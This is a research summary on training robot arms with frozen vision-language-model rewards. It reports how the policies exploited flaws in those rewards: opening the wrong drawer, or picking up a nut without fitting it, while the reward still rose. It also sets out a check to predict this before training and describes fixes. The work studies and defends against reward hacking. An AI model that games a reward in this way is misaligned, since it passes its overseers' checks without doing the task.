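Large vision-language models, which learn from images and text, can also score a robot's camera images. Researchers usually freeze the model and give it a written instruction. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of what happens when an agent trains with these scores as its reward.

The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Robometer, a vision-language model built to judge robot videos, received eight frames of each attempt, and the reward was the probability of success it gave. The agent started from a policy trained on demonstrations and practised for 5,040 simulated episodes. The simulator recorded how far each drawer moved, which gave an independent measure of success. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer did not open far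 enough and the upper one opened more than 20 mm beyond its starting position.

Luo and colleagues then ran some of the policies on a real Franka arm without further training. The table shows the simulated changes in percentage points and the rates on the real arm, from 120 trials per row.

| Reward used in training | Simulated success | Simulated wrong-drawer failures | Real success | Real wrong-drawer failures |
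|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B, another frozen model | +5.9 | +11.6 | – | – |
| True reward | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer raised the agent's success rate but also made it more likely to open the wrong drawer. Someone who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that Robometer worked. Training on the true reward also raised the success rate but did not make wrong-drawer failures more likely, so the learned reward must have caused them to increase. On the real arm, the rate of wrong-drawer failures was 14.2 points higher with Robometer than with the true reward (95% interval 4 to 25).

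Robometer's accuracy gave no warning either. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the starting policy's attempts it was 0.850, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures alone, it was 0.539. Of the 424 failures, only 72 were of this kind, and most of the others made little progress and were easy to reject. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two comparisons:

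$$\tfrac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\tfrac{352}{424}\times 0.914=0.850.$$

Changing the instruction to "pick up the cup" brought Robometer's scores almost to zero, so Robometer did take the type of task into account. The underlying fault showed when the instruction named the top drawer, because Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

### How optimisation changes the mix of outcomes

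Robometer scored successes slightly above wrong-drawer failures, yet both became more common. The explanation comes from a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best new policy produces each complete attempt $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Each attempt thus keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When $\beta$ is large, the factor is close to $1+r/\beta$. If $\bar r_c$ is the mean reward of one kind of outcome and $\bar r$ the mean over all attempts, the share of that outcome changes by a factor of about

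$$\frac{1+\bar r_c/\beta}{1+\bar r/\beta}.$$

The outcome therefore becomes more common whenever its mean reward is above the overall mean. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

The drawer scores illustrate this. The calculation below simplifies by giving every attempt the mean score for its outcome, and uses $\beta=0.5$.

| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share after |
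|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Ordinary failures turn into both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The rule is only approximate for a full policy, which can also learn behaviour that the starting policy never produced. Using individual scores instead of means, Luo and colleagues calculated that wrong-drawer failures should rise by 7.2 points. The measured rise over eight runs was 10.2 points.

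Under strong optimisation, when $\beta$ is small, the few attempts with the highest scores dominate. On a second drawer layout, wrong-drawer failures had an average score of 0.70 and successes 0.63. This difference multiplies the ratio of wrong-drawer failures to successes by 1.15 when $\beta=0.5$ and by 33 when $\beta=0.02$.

Some experiments reached this regime. The agent in these experiments only chose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that steered an unchanging policy, so it could concentrate on whichever scored best. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. A falling success rate is the usual sign that an agent is exploiting its reward, but in the main drawer experiment the exploitation began while success was still rising.

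### Checking and repairing a frozen reward

Researchers can apply the rule before training because it needs only the starting policy's attempts. They label each attempt by outcome, score it with the proposed reward and compare each outcome's mean score with the mean for all attempts. On the drawer task, the reward fails this check if the mean for wrong-drawer failures is above the mean for all attempts.

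The right comparison depends on which outcomes can replace one another. In a second task, the agent had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by position, so it could stack the decoy instead of the target, and the scores to compare were those for the two stacks. The check predicted that training would favour the decoy in one of three arrangements. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

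The check was right in all nine main simulated studies, and seven of its predictions came before training. It required at most 512 attempts, far fewer than a training run. But someone has to know which failure to look for, and the nine studies covered only two tasks.

Luo and colleagues fixed the reward so that opening the wrong drawer no longer scored highly. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, re-rendered the frames and scored them with Robometer. If an attempt had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed no drawer open. The mean score for such failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average of 0.27.

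Training on this reward raised simulated success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original reward. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them. The fix needs no outcome labels, but training has to take place in a simulator, where researchers can move the objects back.

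### Rewriting the instruction from a few demonstrations

An agent can also collect more of a frozen reward without getting better at the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut over a peg, using a general vision-language model to classify each episode as a success or failure. The agent collected more and more reward but never solved the task. The model often labelled an episode successful as soon as the arm had picked up the nut.

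Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction and leaves the model's weights alone. A person labels when each demonstration reaches success. Cutting each demonstration off after every frame then produces many clips, most of them showing an unfinished task. A second vision-language model reads the current instruction and some of the errors it caused, and proposes a new version. The method keeps the new version if it raises

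$$\text{TNR}+0.01\times\text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the fraction of unfinished clips that the reward model correctly rejects and TPR is the fraction of successful clips that it accepts.

On a can-moving task, three demonstrations were enough to reduce false positives from 26.1% to zero, but true positives fell from 100% to 68.8%. The objective rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the model reject everything would score 1.000, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeat the search from several starting points. They accept many missed successes because a false positive teaches the agent the wrong behaviour.

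The new instructions led to better agents in simulation. A real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot succeeded about as often with the new instructions as with a hand-written success test, and 20% more often than with the original instruction after about 100 episodes. The comparison used three training runs per reward.

The false-positive rate of zero applies only to the kinds of failure in the demonstrations, which are early stages of correct behaviour. An expert does not open the wrong drawer, so expert demonstrations contain no examples of that error. Some instructions also described the scene incorrectly, for example by calling a blue stick red, because this made the model's judgements more accurate. Such an instruction may stop working if the lighting or camera changes, which is why Gumbsch and colleagues warn of overfitting.

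Collecting endpoints of successful demonstrations has a similar limitation. In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) propose a frozen reward that compares the robot's final image with such endpoints. They plan to test it on near misses and wrong objects.

### Rewards that keep learning and rewards that stay fixed

The drawer results do not apply directly to a discriminator trained from scratch. Robometer failed because it did not connect the words "middle drawer" to the right part of the image, but a discriminator receives no text instruction. The discriminator also keeps training as the agent learns, so the agent's errors become negative examples.

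Suppose the discriminator receives one final frame per episode and cannot yet tell the two drawers apart. The expert opens a drawer in every episode and the starting policy does so in 31% of episodes, so any open drawer has a log-odds reward of $\log(1/0.31)=1.17$. At this stage the agent would learn both behaviours, as it did with Robometer.

Once the agent opens some drawer in every episode, that reward falls to zero, and the discriminator can reduce its loss only by finding another difference. If half of the agent's episodes end with the upper drawer open instead of the middle one, the discriminator can learn to tell the drawers apart, which corrects the error the agent was exploiting. The reward for the middle drawer then rises to $\log(1/0.5)=0.69$, and the reward for the upper one becomes strongly negative.

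But the same pressure favours any other difference, such as the colour of the gripper or a human's speed, and the discriminator may learn that first. The correction also works only if the discriminator's inputs contain the relevant information. With joint positions alone, it could distinguish the drawers by the height of the arm but not detect whether a drawer had opened.

With a frozen reward, a score of 0.6 means the same at the start of training as at the end, so researchers can compare agents, test the reward on known failures and predict some of its effects before a robot moves. But the agent can exploit an error in the reward for as long as it trains. Gentler optimisation only slows this exploitation. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.

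The score from a discriminator trained alongside the agent has no such fixed meaning, because it also falls as the agent catches up with the expert. Testing one version of the discriminator therefore does not show that the next version is reliable. Once the discriminator is frozen, an agent can exploit it in the same way as Robometer.

A compromise is to train the reward on the agent's failures between training runs and freeze it during each run. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled attempts, including some by earlier agents that had trained on learned rewards. They then froze the classifier and used it as the only reward for further training from the second drawer layout's starting policy. Across six runs, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. The simulator provided the labels, but a person would have to provide them for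 a real robot.
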